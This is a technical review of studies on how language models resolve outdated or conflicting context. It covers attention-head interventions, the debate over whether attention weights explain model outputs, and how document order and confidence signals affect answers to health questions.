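Guo and colleagues also intervened earlier, in the attention scores themselves. In selected heads, at the last position of the prompt, they raised the scores of the current value and lowered those of the old values by the same amount β:

- current value: new score = s + β
- old values: new score = s − β
- all other positions: new score = s

After the softmax, the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old values is multiplied by exp(2β). If a head gives 5% of its attention to the current value and 15% to old values, setting β = 1 changes the ratio from 1:3 to about 2.5:1.

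A fixed β is too weak for some prompts and unnecessary for others. The adaptive version chooses β separately for each head and prompt:

β = (m − ln(attention on current value / attention on old values)) / 2

Here m is the logarithm of the desired ratio, and β is limited to between 0 and 8. With m = 4, the target is about 55 to 1, so the head in the example needs a β of about 2.5. A head that already exceeds the target stays unchanged.

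The experiment used 240 of the 1,200 dialogues to choose the heads and settings and kept the other 960 for testing. In the adaptive version, Guo and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly a small change in their attention would affect the answer scores, then selected 16 or 32 per model.

The table gives accuracy on the test dialogues in percent. The reminder is a message just before the question that states the current value.

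| Model | Original | Redirected | Reminder | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive β* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.46 | 95.21 | 99.27 | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.71 | 93.12 | 68.85 | 514 of 541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.71 | 88.63 | 65.38 | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.42 | 81.35 | 98.44 | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.08 | 91.88 | 82.81 | 407 of 455 |
| *Fixed β* | | | | |
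| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.60 | 68.85 | 88.02 | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.52 | 41.67 | 98.54 | 13 of 491 |

Redirection preserved at least 98% of correct answers in every model. The choice of positions and heads mattered. Applying the method to random positions changed average accuracy by less than half a point, and using random heads reduced it. Reversing the direction made every model worse.

Redirection failed in Qwen2.5-14B, but this does not show that it stops working in larger models. That model received a fixed β in only eight heads. Guo and colleagues chose those heads because their attention leaned more towards old values on wrong answers than on correct ones, without selecting for whether changing them affected the answer. Heads that look different on errors may not control the answer. But the weaker method could also explain the failure, and nobody has tried the adaptive version on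 this model.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, average attention to old values was not clearly higher when the model made errors, yet redirecting attention corrected 85% of them. Redirecting attention can therefore fix an answer even when the usual attention measurement shows no clear fault. This doesn't prove that attention caused the errors, and Guo and colleagues say their results do not establish a shared cause across models.

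The large gains also depend partly on how the benchmark defines a correct answer. Half of the dialogues contain an ambiguous "still thinking about" remark that mentions the old value. The program that locates the values does not count this remark as an update, so redirection lowers the attention to the old value in it. Some of the corrected errors therefore come from the intervention imposing one reading of an unclear sentence.

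### The answer comes from outside the model

Redirection has the same basic limitation as steering. Before it changes any attention head, a program finds the latest update in the dialogue and marks which words belong to the current value, using a list of possible values and the benchmark's sentence patterns. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, this program could answer the question by itself. The 95.21% accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B therefore measures how well the model follows an answer supplied from outside, not how well its attention identifies the correct one.

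A plain reminder uses the same information and requires no access to the model's internals. It beat redirection in all three Qwen models and in Mistral, but did worse in both Llama models and in Gemma. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 65.38% of the questions correctly even though the preceding message contained the answer.

Karim and colleagues also tested reminders, repeating the correct value every 128 tokens in the filler text. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. Llama-3.2-3B also improved greatly at that length, but when it had to give the first of several values after 2,048 tokens, its accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues attribute this failure to the model no longer answering with any of the candidate values. They designed a control with reminders of the wrong value but did not report its results, so it's unclear whether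 the models would follow a false reminder just as readily.

An experimenter can also supply information about which value is valid without supplying the answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models guidance that had since been withdrawn and a date for which to answer. Each pair of prompts contained the same guidance and question, but one date fell before the withdrawal and the other after it. They then swapped the hidden states at the date's position between the two prompts.

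Copying the earlier date's state into the later prompt shifted the preference towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. The same swap at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect. The test used at most 20 pairs per model, and only pairs where the model already preferred the right answer for each date.

Here the experimenter changed the model's information about the date, and the later layers used it to produce a different answer. But the models used dates well only when the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying. With that statement, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases Ahmed and colleagues tested. When they changed only the date, the models' answers changed little.

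## Three further tests of what attention weights reveal

Redirecting attention to the current value corrected many errors in the preference dialogues, but a program had to find that value first. Researchers were already debating in 2019 whether attention weights alone can explain an answer. They mostly used small text classifiers built on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

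Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such networks to classify film reviews, news and medical records, and to answer questions. They reasoned that if attention explains an answer, the words with the most attention should matter most, and moving the attention should change the answer. Neither prediction held reliably. They ranked words by attention and by how sensitive the output was to each one. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also shuffled the attention weights among the words. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but a typical shuffle changed its prediction by only 0.006.

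Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set one weight at a time to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. In one type of classifier, across four datasets, the decision stayed the same in 84% to 90% of texts whether they removed the most attended sentence or a random one. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the most attended sentence, so attention was a noisy guide to importance. But in 10 of 16 models, they could change the decision for most texts with fewer removals by ranking items by how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the output, rather than by attention weight.

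Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks that gave every word equal weight. On two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01. Networks hardly needed attention for those tasks, so finding other weights that work as well proves little. On diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

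Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes records, it scored 0.753 with the original network's weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to make the same predictions while attending to different words. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

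Most of this evidence doesn't apply well to a model that has to copy one value. Dozens of words can mark a review as negative, so moving attention between them often makes no difference, but the current president's name may appear only once. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the attention weights disrupted Jain and Wallace's networks much more when they had to pick an answer out of a news article.

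Another part of the 2019 results does apply to language models. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention matched importance poorly because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into each word's hidden state before computing attention. In networks without this mixing, the correlation between attention and importance on film reviews was about 0.65. Language models mix information between positions in every layer, so a head that attends to "Mattarella" in a late layer reads a hidden state that may also contain information about earlier names. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how the dispute led researchers to disable individual heads instead of only looking at their attention weights.

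### A later session that silently replaces an earlier one

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared attention on right and wrong answers in recent language models. Each of its 400 scenarios places two relevant conversations in a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. The later session never mentions cycling, but the injury makes the earlier routine a bad basis for advice.

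In half of the scenarios, both sessions concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the model has to infer that a change in one fact invalidates another, as with the broken leg.

Chao and colleagues used three kinds of question for each scenario. In the first, they asked directly whether the old fact still held. In the second, they wrote as if it did, for instance by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan for someone who rides every day. In the third, they made an everyday request, such as a plan for this week's commute, without mentioning either session. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. The two models whose attention they examined, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, got 14.6% and 31.3%.

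For each layer, they calculated how much attention the question gave to a session:

session attention = (sum of the weights from all question tokens to all session tokens, over all heads) / (number of heads × number of question tokens)

A score of 0.03 means the average question token gave the whole session 3% of its attention. A session could get attention just because of its position in the history, so Chao and colleagues calculated the same score for the unrelated session next to it. Both relevant sessions scored clearly higher than their neighbours. However, the later session's tokens gave the earlier session hardly more attention than they gave its neighbour. There is therefore little sign that the models had connected the two statements before the question arrived, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models gather information about a box only when asked about it.

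One test compared right and wrong answers by dividing attention to the new session by attention to the old one. If 3% of the question's attention goes to the broken-leg session and 2% to the cycling session, the ratio is 1.5. On the everyday requests, correct answers tended to have higher ratios, particularly in the middle layers.

The evidence for this difference is thin. Chao and colleagues sampled at most 20 instances for each combination of conflict type and correctness, and they present the results as curves, without an AUROC or similar measure of separation. Qwen3.5-9B answered only 15 of the 200 everyday requests correctly in the harder half of the scenarios, so its sample of correct answers there was even smaller. Chao and colleagues excluded questions that took the old fact for granted because the models almost never answered them correctly.

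The right and wrong answers also come from different scenarios. Some later sessions are probably easier to connect to the question, which could both increase the attention they receive and make a correct answer more likely. In that case the ratio would reflect the difficulty of the scenario and might not be the reason the model answers correctly.

The ratio can't be used to tell which of several answers to the same prompt is wrong, although comparing such answers would remove this problem. The model computes the attention from the question before it writes any of the answer, so the ratio is the same for every answer to that prompt, apart from small numerical differences. The answers can still vary. When Chao and colleagues repeated the everyday requests on a fixed set of 20 scenarios, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, or one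 scenario. The ratio can therefore at best estimate how likely a prompt is to produce an error.

Calculating it also requires knowing which two of the 50 sessions matter and which is newer. Someone who knew that could point the model to the newer session, but this would not always be enough. Chao and colleagues tested LightMem, a memory system that stores past conversations and retrieves relevant pieces for the model. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of the everyday requests, but 78.6% of the answers based on that evidence were still wrong. To plan a commute for someone with a broken leg, for example, the model must attend to the right session and also infer that the person can't cycle.

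### Where a head attends and what it passes on

An attention head's output is a sum of the value vectors at each position, scaled by the attention weights. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced the weights and the value vectors separately.

Their prompts combine a written procedure, which they call a skill, with a retrieved text. For example, the procedure requires vegan cooking, the user asks for tiramisu, and the retrieved recipe contains eggs and mascarpone. The model should reject those ingredients but use the rest of the recipe. Each of the 1,271 tasks also has versions in which the retrieved text supports the procedure. Nine models gave valid answers 25.7% of the time with conflicting text, compared with 78.2% when the text restated what the procedure required and 72.8% when it added compatible details.

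Given the procedure alone, with no retrieved text, the models gave valid answers 32.7% of the time. Conflicting text lowered that rate by only seven percentage points, while supporting text raised it by at least 40. Most of the difference between the two conditions therefore comes from the benefit of supporting text, which affects how to interpret the replacement experiment.

For that experiment, Jiang and colleagues measured a model's preference as the log-probability of the valid answers minus that of the invalid ones, usually within the first few tokens of the answer. They ran each task once with supporting text and once with conflicting text. In the conflicting run, they then replaced what attention contributed from a chosen part of the prompt. The full replacement used both the attention weights and the value vectors from the supporting run. One partial replacement used only the weights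 from that run, and the other used only the value vectors. The table shows how much of the full replacement's effect each partial replacement recovered.

| Model | Whole prompt: value vectors | Whole prompt: attention weights | Retrieved text: value vectors | Retrieved text: attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3% | 15.1% | 55.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.7% | 12.2% | 52.4% | 17.7% |
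| Llama-2-13B | 64.8% | 12.1% | 70.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.6% | 8.5% | 84.7% | 26.3% |

Value vectors recovered more in every case. The percentages need not add up to 100 because the two factors are multiplied together.

Within the retrieved text, however, the design strongly favours the value vectors. Value vectors from the supporting text can bring the valid answer into the conflicting run. The attention weights can only redistribute attention over the conflicting text, which recommends eggs and mascarpone, and Jiang and colleagues made sure that the conflicting texts did not contain the valid answer's key terms. The two texts are also worded differently, so the replacement applies weights meant for the words of one text to the words of the other. The small effect of the weights therefore doesn't show that attention plays a minor role when both answers are in the prompt.

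Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on this comparison. They looked for directions in the attention output that consistently separated conflicting from supporting runs, then removed those directions from new conflicting runs. Removing directions found in the retrieved text improved Llama-3-8B's preference for the valid answer by 0.113. Removing those found in the rest of the prompt improved it by 0.632, and removing random directions had almost no effect. The task description comes after the retrieved text, so its tokens may already have absorbed information about the eggs. A plot of attention weights would show that the model attended to the task description, but not that it got information about the eggs from there. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing in recurrent networks.

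Jiang and colleagues also changed what attention passed on in two models, then let the models finish their answers. Llama-3-8B's valid answers rose from 38 to 51 out of 219, and Qwen3-14B's from 56 to 68. These gains were larger than those from random replacements, but more than two thirds of the answers were still invalid.

### Scoring heads by what they write

A related method measures how much each head contributes to the right answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates it with a question whose answer is "Yuki", a person the text connects with the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but adds almost nothing to the logit for "Yuki", while another gives it 0.08 and adds 1.3. Ranking the heads by attention would put the first one higher.

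For each position, the method multiplies a head's attention weight by the amount that the position's value vector, after passing through the head's output weights, would add to the answer's logit. The head's score is the sum of these products over the relevant passage minus the sum over the same amount of other text. Unlike the copying score of Wu, Wang and colleagues, this method can find a head that attends to one word and raises the logit of another.

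When Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads that their method scored highest in Qwen3-8B, the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the 50 heads with the highest copying scores lowered it only to 0.292. But the two methods also differ in how they combine positions. Choosing heads by attention weights alone, combined in Gema and colleagues' way, lowered the overlap to 0.148. Much of the improvement therefore did not come from measuring what the heads write. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the 20 heads chosen by attention alone did more damage than disabling the 20 chosen by the full score, though the full score was more consistent across the six models.

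Calculating the score requires knowing the correct answer, so users can't rely on it to find that answer. In experiments on old values, researchers could use the score to test whether a head that attends to the current value also promotes that value, much as Guo and colleagues did with their transmission margin in Pythia-160M.

### More attention to function words

Changing attention can also have little effect because the extra attention goes to the wrong place. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context across a sentence. They added a constant δ to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer.

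With δ = 2, the largest value Dangal and Shakya tried, average attention to function words rose by 16% to 24%, but the results did not consistently improve. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant gain at any distance. OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, though that test used only two random seeds.

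Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain and that the amount of attention they receive matters little. The experiment is too weak to support this in general. The models had between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for words five tokens back, but many of their tests concerned words 40 to 90 tokens back. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", but their only formula for it describes how attention falls with distance, so it is unclear whether the percentage points measure better predictions.

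The rise is also surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its attention weight relative to any unboosted token by about 7.4. In a head that gave function words 20% of its attention, their share should rise to 65%. An increase of between 16% and 24% would make sense if function words already received about 80% of the attention. Alternatively, the measurement may have included other words, since OPT's starting value, 0.0113, equals the average for all tokens at that distance in an earlier experiment in the same paper.

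The main limitation for a question about competing values is that the intervention boosted words such as "the" and "of" whether or not they had anything to do with the answer. Dangal and Shakya's result therefore doesn't contradict the gains that Guo and colleagues got by redirecting attention to the current value.

A second experiment by Dangal and Shakya is closer to the problem of competing values. They put four invented names in a prompt and checked whether the model ranked the right one above the other three. With the target fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 58.5%. Llama's attention fades faster, so its lower score is what one would expect if fading attention harmed retrieval, yet they present the result as evidence that fading does not predict retrieval. Their view has better support from the fact that both models did better at 80 tokens than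 at 10, even though attention falls with distance. However, that comparison is confounded because moving the target further back also changed the spacing between the facts.

### When the weights locate the failure

Guo and colleagues traced old-value errors largely to where heads attend, while Jiang and colleagues traced invalid answers mainly to what heads pass on. Much of this disagreement comes from what each pair of runs held constant. As an invented example, suppose a head's effect on the answer is each position's attention weight times that position's content, where positive content favours the correct answer.

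In the update lists, both runs contain the same values. For example, if the current value has a content of +2 and the old value −2, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the successful run produce an effect of +1.2, while weights of 0.3 and 0.7 in the failed run produce −0.8. Replacing the failed run's weights with those from the successful run repairs it completely. Replacing the contents does nothing because they were already the same.

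Now suppose the runs use different retrieved texts. The key phrase has a weight of 0.5 and a content of +2 in the supporting run, and a weight of 0.6 and a content of −2 in the conflicting run. Its effect is therefore +1.0 in the supporting run and −1.2 in the conflicting run. Replacing only the content in the conflicting run changes the effect from −1.2 to +1.2, while replacing only the weight changes it to −1.0. Content now appears to explain nearly all of the difference between the runs, although the head works the same way in both examples.

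Attention weights are therefore most informative when each candidate value has its own place in the prompt and the model only has to copy the right one. They are less informative when the model must draw an inference, as with the broken leg, or when the hidden states of other words already reflect the conflict.

A fairer comparison of weights and value vectors would keep the retrieved text identical and change only the procedure. For example, two prompts could include the same tiramisu recipe, with one requiring vegan cooking and the other a classic dessert. Both runs would then have the same possible answers in the recipe, and the replacement would apply each weight to the word it came from. If the procedure came after the recipe, the recipe's value vectors would be identical in both runs because a language model reads from left to right. Only the weights on the recipe could differ. If the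 procedure came first, the model could also represent "eggs" differently as it read the recipe. The experiment could then test whether the model rejects an ingredient by attending to it less or by passing on different information about it.

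## Two health documents that disagree: token probabilities and document order

In the tiramisu prompts, the written procedure had priority over the retrieved recipe, so the prompt determined which ingredients were allowed. Two web pages that disagree about a medical treatment usually come with no rule for which one to trust. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave models pairs of such pages and measured how the probabilities of "yes" and "no" changed with the documents and their order.

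### The questions and the five prompts

The questions come from a dataset that Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) introduced in *HealthContradict*. Each of its 920 items contains a yes/no question, such as "Can exercise lower cholesterol?", an answer that experts took from scientific evidence, and two web pages, one supporting the answer and one contradicting it. The pages average 2,347 words, and many are informal advice for consumers.

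The 920 items contain only 81 distinct questions, because the same question appears with different pairs of pages. Always answering "no" would be correct for 73.5% of the items.

Han and colleagues tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, a medical version of it called Meditron3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4, and three Qwen models. They asked each question with no document, with only the correct document, with only the incorrect one, and with both in either order. They switched off the reasoning mode in the two Qwen models that use it by default, so the results describe immediate answers. A model that first compared the two documents in writing might do better.

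### Confidence, entropy and logit margin

Han and colleagues applied the softmax to the logits of YES and NO alone, so the two probabilities, p_YES and p_NO, add up to 1. They calculated three signals from these numbers:

- confidence = the larger of p_YES and p_NO
- entropy = H, as defined earlier, for p_YES and p_NO
- logit margin = logit of the chosen answer − logit of the other answer

Given the correct page about exercise and cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with a logit margin of 5.91. Since exp(5.91) is about 369, the odds were 369 to 1, the confidence was 369/370 or 0.997, and the entropy was about 0.02. A margin of 2 would give a confidence of 0.88 and an entropy of 0.37, and a tie would give 0.5 and 0.69.

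With only two possible answers, the margin determines the other two signals, so all three rank a model's answers in the same order. But they behave differently when averaged, because an increase in the margin from 10 to 14 is large but raises confidence by less than 0.0001.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's answers to the cholesterol question in all five conditions. The correct answer is "yes".

| Documents | Answer | Logit margin | Confidence |
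|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 16.64 | 1.000 |
| Correct only | Yes | 5.91 | 0.997 |
| Incorrect only | No | 27.63 | 1.000 |
| Both, correct first | Yes | 9.44 | 1.000 |
| Both, incorrect first | No | 14.00 | 1.000 |

Swapping the order of the two pages changed the model's answer, and the model gave its answer a probability close to 1 in both orders. The margin was larger for the wrong answer, "no", so someone who ran both orders and kept the more confident answer would have chosen it.

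The two pages contradict each other less than their labels suggest. The passage from the "correct" page says that exercise raises a protective kind of cholesterol and lowers triglycerides, a different kind of fat. The "incorrect" page says only that exercise doesn't lower cholesterol *directly*. A careful reader could accept both statements, so a model's uncertainty between them would be reasonable.

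### Accuracy and error detection

These are the averages over the six models. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Documents | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct only | 0.916 | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect only | 0.425 | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Both, correct first | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect first | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.168 |

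Confidence predicted errors fairly well when the prompt contained the correct page, but was useless when it contained only the incorrect one. The AUROC in the second case was 0.477, which means that wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than right ones. This is plausible, because a right answer had to contradict the only document in the prompt, while a wrong answer could simply follow it.

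Reading both pages didn't help on average. With the correct page first, the models were as accurate as they were with no documents. With the incorrect page first, they did worse than a program that always answers "no".

A model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even when its confidence in any one answer is a weak guide to whether that answer is right. With the incorrect page first, Meditron3-8B had a calibration error of 0.022, the lowest of the six models, but its AUROC was 0.654.

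### Reversing the order

| Model | Accuracy, correct first | Accuracy, incorrect first | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% |

All six models did better when the correct page came first, though the difference for Qwen3.5-9B was small enough to be due to chance. The significance tests overstate the precision of these results because they treat the 920 items as independent, when many share a question.

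Each item has only two possible answers, so a model that changes its answer when the pages are swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders. The frequency of each outcome can therefore be calculated from the averages. The model was right in both orders for 68% of the items and wrong in both for 14%. It gave the answer from whichever page came first in about 15% of the items, and from whichever came second in about 4%. Qwen3-8B was the most one-sided, following the first page in about 146 items and the second in 6.

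Confidence hardly registered any of this. Putting the incorrect page first lowered average accuracy by 11.1 percentage points but average confidence by only 1.1.

The preference for the first page may depend on details of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues tested Meditron3-8B on the same items, its accuracy was almost the same whether the correct page came first (79.6%) or second (79.8%). Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with the correct page second. The Meditron results may differ between the two studies because Han and colleagues put their prompts into the models' chat format. The effect also occurs in a larger model, GPT-4o, whose accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests fell from 94.5% to 81.1% when the incorrect page came first.

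Wording also changes the size of the effect. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's small Gemma 4-e4b model two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". Fitch swapped both the order of the documents and their recommended words, so that any general bias toward one word would cancel out. Moving a document from second to first place raised the odds of its answer under all ten phrasings, by factors ranging from 1.4 to 5.9. The test used only 13 pairs of words.

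The same preference appears with larger groups of documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected an average of nine web passages on each of 1,635 contested questions and found that models gave more weight to the passages that came first. Passages that repeated one opposing argument in different words reversed 70% to 77% of the answers, compared with 63% to 68% for passages with distinct arguments. These questions have no agreed answer, so the experiment could not measure accuracy.

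### Does confidence follow the dominant document?

Han and colleagues started with one page and added the opposing one to test whether confidence reflects contradiction. If it does, confidence should fall when the second page is added.

Adding an incorrect page to a correct one lowered the average margin in all six models. The average drop was 2.4 points when the incorrect page came second and 3.8 when it came first. Adding a correct page before an incorrect one raised the margin by 0.2 to 3.9 points in Phi-4 and the three Qwen models, lowered it in Llama-3.1-8B, and barely changed it in Meditron3-8B. Adding the correct page after the incorrect one raised the margin in only two models.

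Han and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty often reflects the document that dominates its answer, rather than the contradiction between the two documents. If the first document dominates, the model can be very confident in its answer even though the second document contradicts it.

What the models learned in training may also explain the rise in confidence. Without any documents, they answered correctly 82% of the time, so an incorrect page usually contradicted their training. Adding the correct page then supported the answer they would have given without documents, which could increase their confidence even though the two documents conflicted. Position must still matter, because the same correct page raised confidence more when it came first.

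These averages are also hard to interpret because the margin always measures the lead of the answer the model gave, even if that answer has changed. On the cholesterol question, Qwen3-8B's margin was 27.63 for "no" with the incorrect page alone and 9.44 for "yes" after the correct page went in front of it. This counts as an 18-point fall in certainty, although the logits moved 37 points towards "yes". Subtracting the wrong answer's logit from the correct answer's in every condition would have shown both the direction and the size of the change.

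Confidence that models state as a percentage behaves similarly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, compared prompts that contained one correct passage with prompts that added two passages supporting a false answer. With the added passages, Llama-3.1-8B and a small DeepSeek model stated about the same average confidence, but their calibration error rose by roughly a third.

Models may still represent the conflict internally. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states distinguished conflicting prompts from consistent ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 for most kinds of conflict.

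### Deciding when not to answer

Compared with answering every question, declining those with the lowest confidence improved accuracy in only one of the two hardest conditions. It raised accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on how many questions the system declined, when the prompt contained both pages with the incorrect one first. It lowered accuracy slightly when the prompt contained only the incorrect page.

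Han and colleagues therefore combined confidence with a trained detector:

score = (1 − α) × confidence − α × risk

The risk is the detector's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the model is confidently wrong. The paper sets α to 0.5. In an invented example, one answer has a confidence of 0.95 and a risk of 0.6, and another has a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.1. The first scores 0.175 and the second scores 0.35, so the system would keep the less confident answer first.

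The detector is a simple classifier, like a linear probe, but its inputs are the three uncertainty signals and numerical representations of the question and the documents. Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each model and condition, using 80% of the items for training and the other 184 for testing. They counted an answer as confidently wrong if it was wrong and its confidence was above 0.7.

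The table gives the average accuracy on the questions that the system answered.

| Documents | Target share answered | Confidence only | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect only | 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% |
| Incorrect only | 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% |
| Incorrect only | 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% |
| Both, incorrect first | 75% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| Both, incorrect first | 50% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| Both, incorrect first | 25% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

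The largest gains are somewhat exaggerated because the models answered different shares of the questions with the two methods. At the 25% target with only the incorrect page, the share answered was 22% with the combined score and 38% with confidence. Qwen3-4B answered 78% of the questions at all three targets when using confidence, probably because so many of its confidence values had rounded to exactly 1 and could not be ranked. Ranking by logit margin would have avoided most of these ties. Llama-3.1-8B and Meditron3-8B answered similar shares with both methods and still gained 33 and 36 points at the lowest target.

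A more serious concern is that the detector may have learned which questions a given model usually gets wrong, such as the one about cholesterol, without learning anything about conflicting evidence. The 920 items cover only 81 questions, so a random split puts most questions in both the training set and the test set. Keeping all the items for one question on the same side of the split would have prevented this, but Han and colleagues do not report doing so.

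The training also relies on knowing which condition applies. Someone who knew that every document was false could answer correctly by saying the opposite, or, if they knew that the incorrect page always came first, by following the second. In ordinary use nobody knows this, and the experiment did not test a single detector on a mixture of conditions.

The order effect suggests running the model with both document orders and declining to answer if the results differ, which is simpler and needs no training. Han and colleagues did not try this method, but the published averages imply that the models would have answered 81% of the questions and got about 83% of those right. That is slightly better than the combined score's 79.6% at the 75% target, although the 83% comes from all 920 items and the 79.6% from only the 184 test items. The method doubles the computation, and it cannot catch the 14%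 of items that the models got wrong in both orders.

### A test that looks like transfer

Han and colleagues also trained a "cross-condition detector". The table compares the AUROCs of this detector, the main detector and confidence for detecting errors.

| Documents | Confidence | Main detector | Cross-condition detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect only | 0.478 | 0.718 | 0.460 |
| Both, incorrect first | 0.655 | 0.725 | 0.581 |

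The main detector and the cross-condition detector both used inputs from the condition on which they were tested, but their training labels differed. The main detector learned from confidently wrong answers, while the cross-condition detector learned to flag any item on which the model's confidence was more than 0.3 lower than with the correct page alone. The drop from 0.718 to 0.460 therefore does not show that a detector trained in one condition fails in another, despite the name "cross-condition."

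A large drop in confidence is therefore an unreliable sign that an answer is wrong. When the model was given only the incorrect page, the drop was slightly worse than chance at identifying wrong answers. This could happen if the model loses confidence when it rejects a false page and answers correctly, but stays confident when it accepts the page and answers incorrectly. The study did not test whether a detector trained on one arrangement of documents works on another.

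### Correct by recency and correct by fact

In the update lists and preference dialogues, the latest valid update was correct by definition. But the newer of two health pages about cholesterol may be the false one, and the order in which a search tool returns them doesn't indicate which is correct.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) recommends different responses depending on why sources disagree. If the answer has changed over time, a model should prefer the most recent one. If a source is false, the model should disregard it, and if research findings genuinely conflict, it should describe the disagreement. A yes/no test doesn't let the model describe a disagreement, even when the evidence is mixed.

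Suppose a large new trial overturned the accepted view of a treatment, changing the correct answer from "yes" to "no". The two web pages would stay the same, and so would the model's attention weights, hidden states and token probabilities when it read them. No signal computed from that prompt could therefore identify the correct answer both before and after the trial. In an update list, by contrast, the correct answer can change only if the text changes.

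A signal that favours the true health page must therefore rely on what the model learned in training about the treatment or about what reliable pages tend to look like. Signs of reliability can mislead, because anyone can put "official guideline" at the top of a false document. In Fitch's experiment, labelling documents as an official guideline or a recent team update had about four times as much influence as their order. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed cues about which source was newer more reliably than cues about which source was more trustworthy. Models in that study also generally did better when the most recent source came later in the prompt, so the preference for the first document isn't universal.

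Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of conflict. GPT-5 answered 68.0% of questions correctly when the evidence came from different times and 61.5% when some of it was false. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 65.7% and 38.6%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 19.5% and 27.5%. The two sets of questions came from different sources, so differences in difficulty may explain some of these gaps.

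Liu and colleagues propose that when passages contradict each other, a model should rely on what it learned in training, because it can't reliably identify which passage is true. This would have worked fairly well on the health questions. The six models averaged 82.4% with no documents and 77.0% with both documents, across the two orders. But people have discussed exercise and cholesterol online for decades, so the models had probably learned much of this in training. The same rule would be useless for two conflicting blood-pressure readings in a patient's chart, because the model has learned nothing about them.

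## Misleading passages: raw uncertainty and trained detectors

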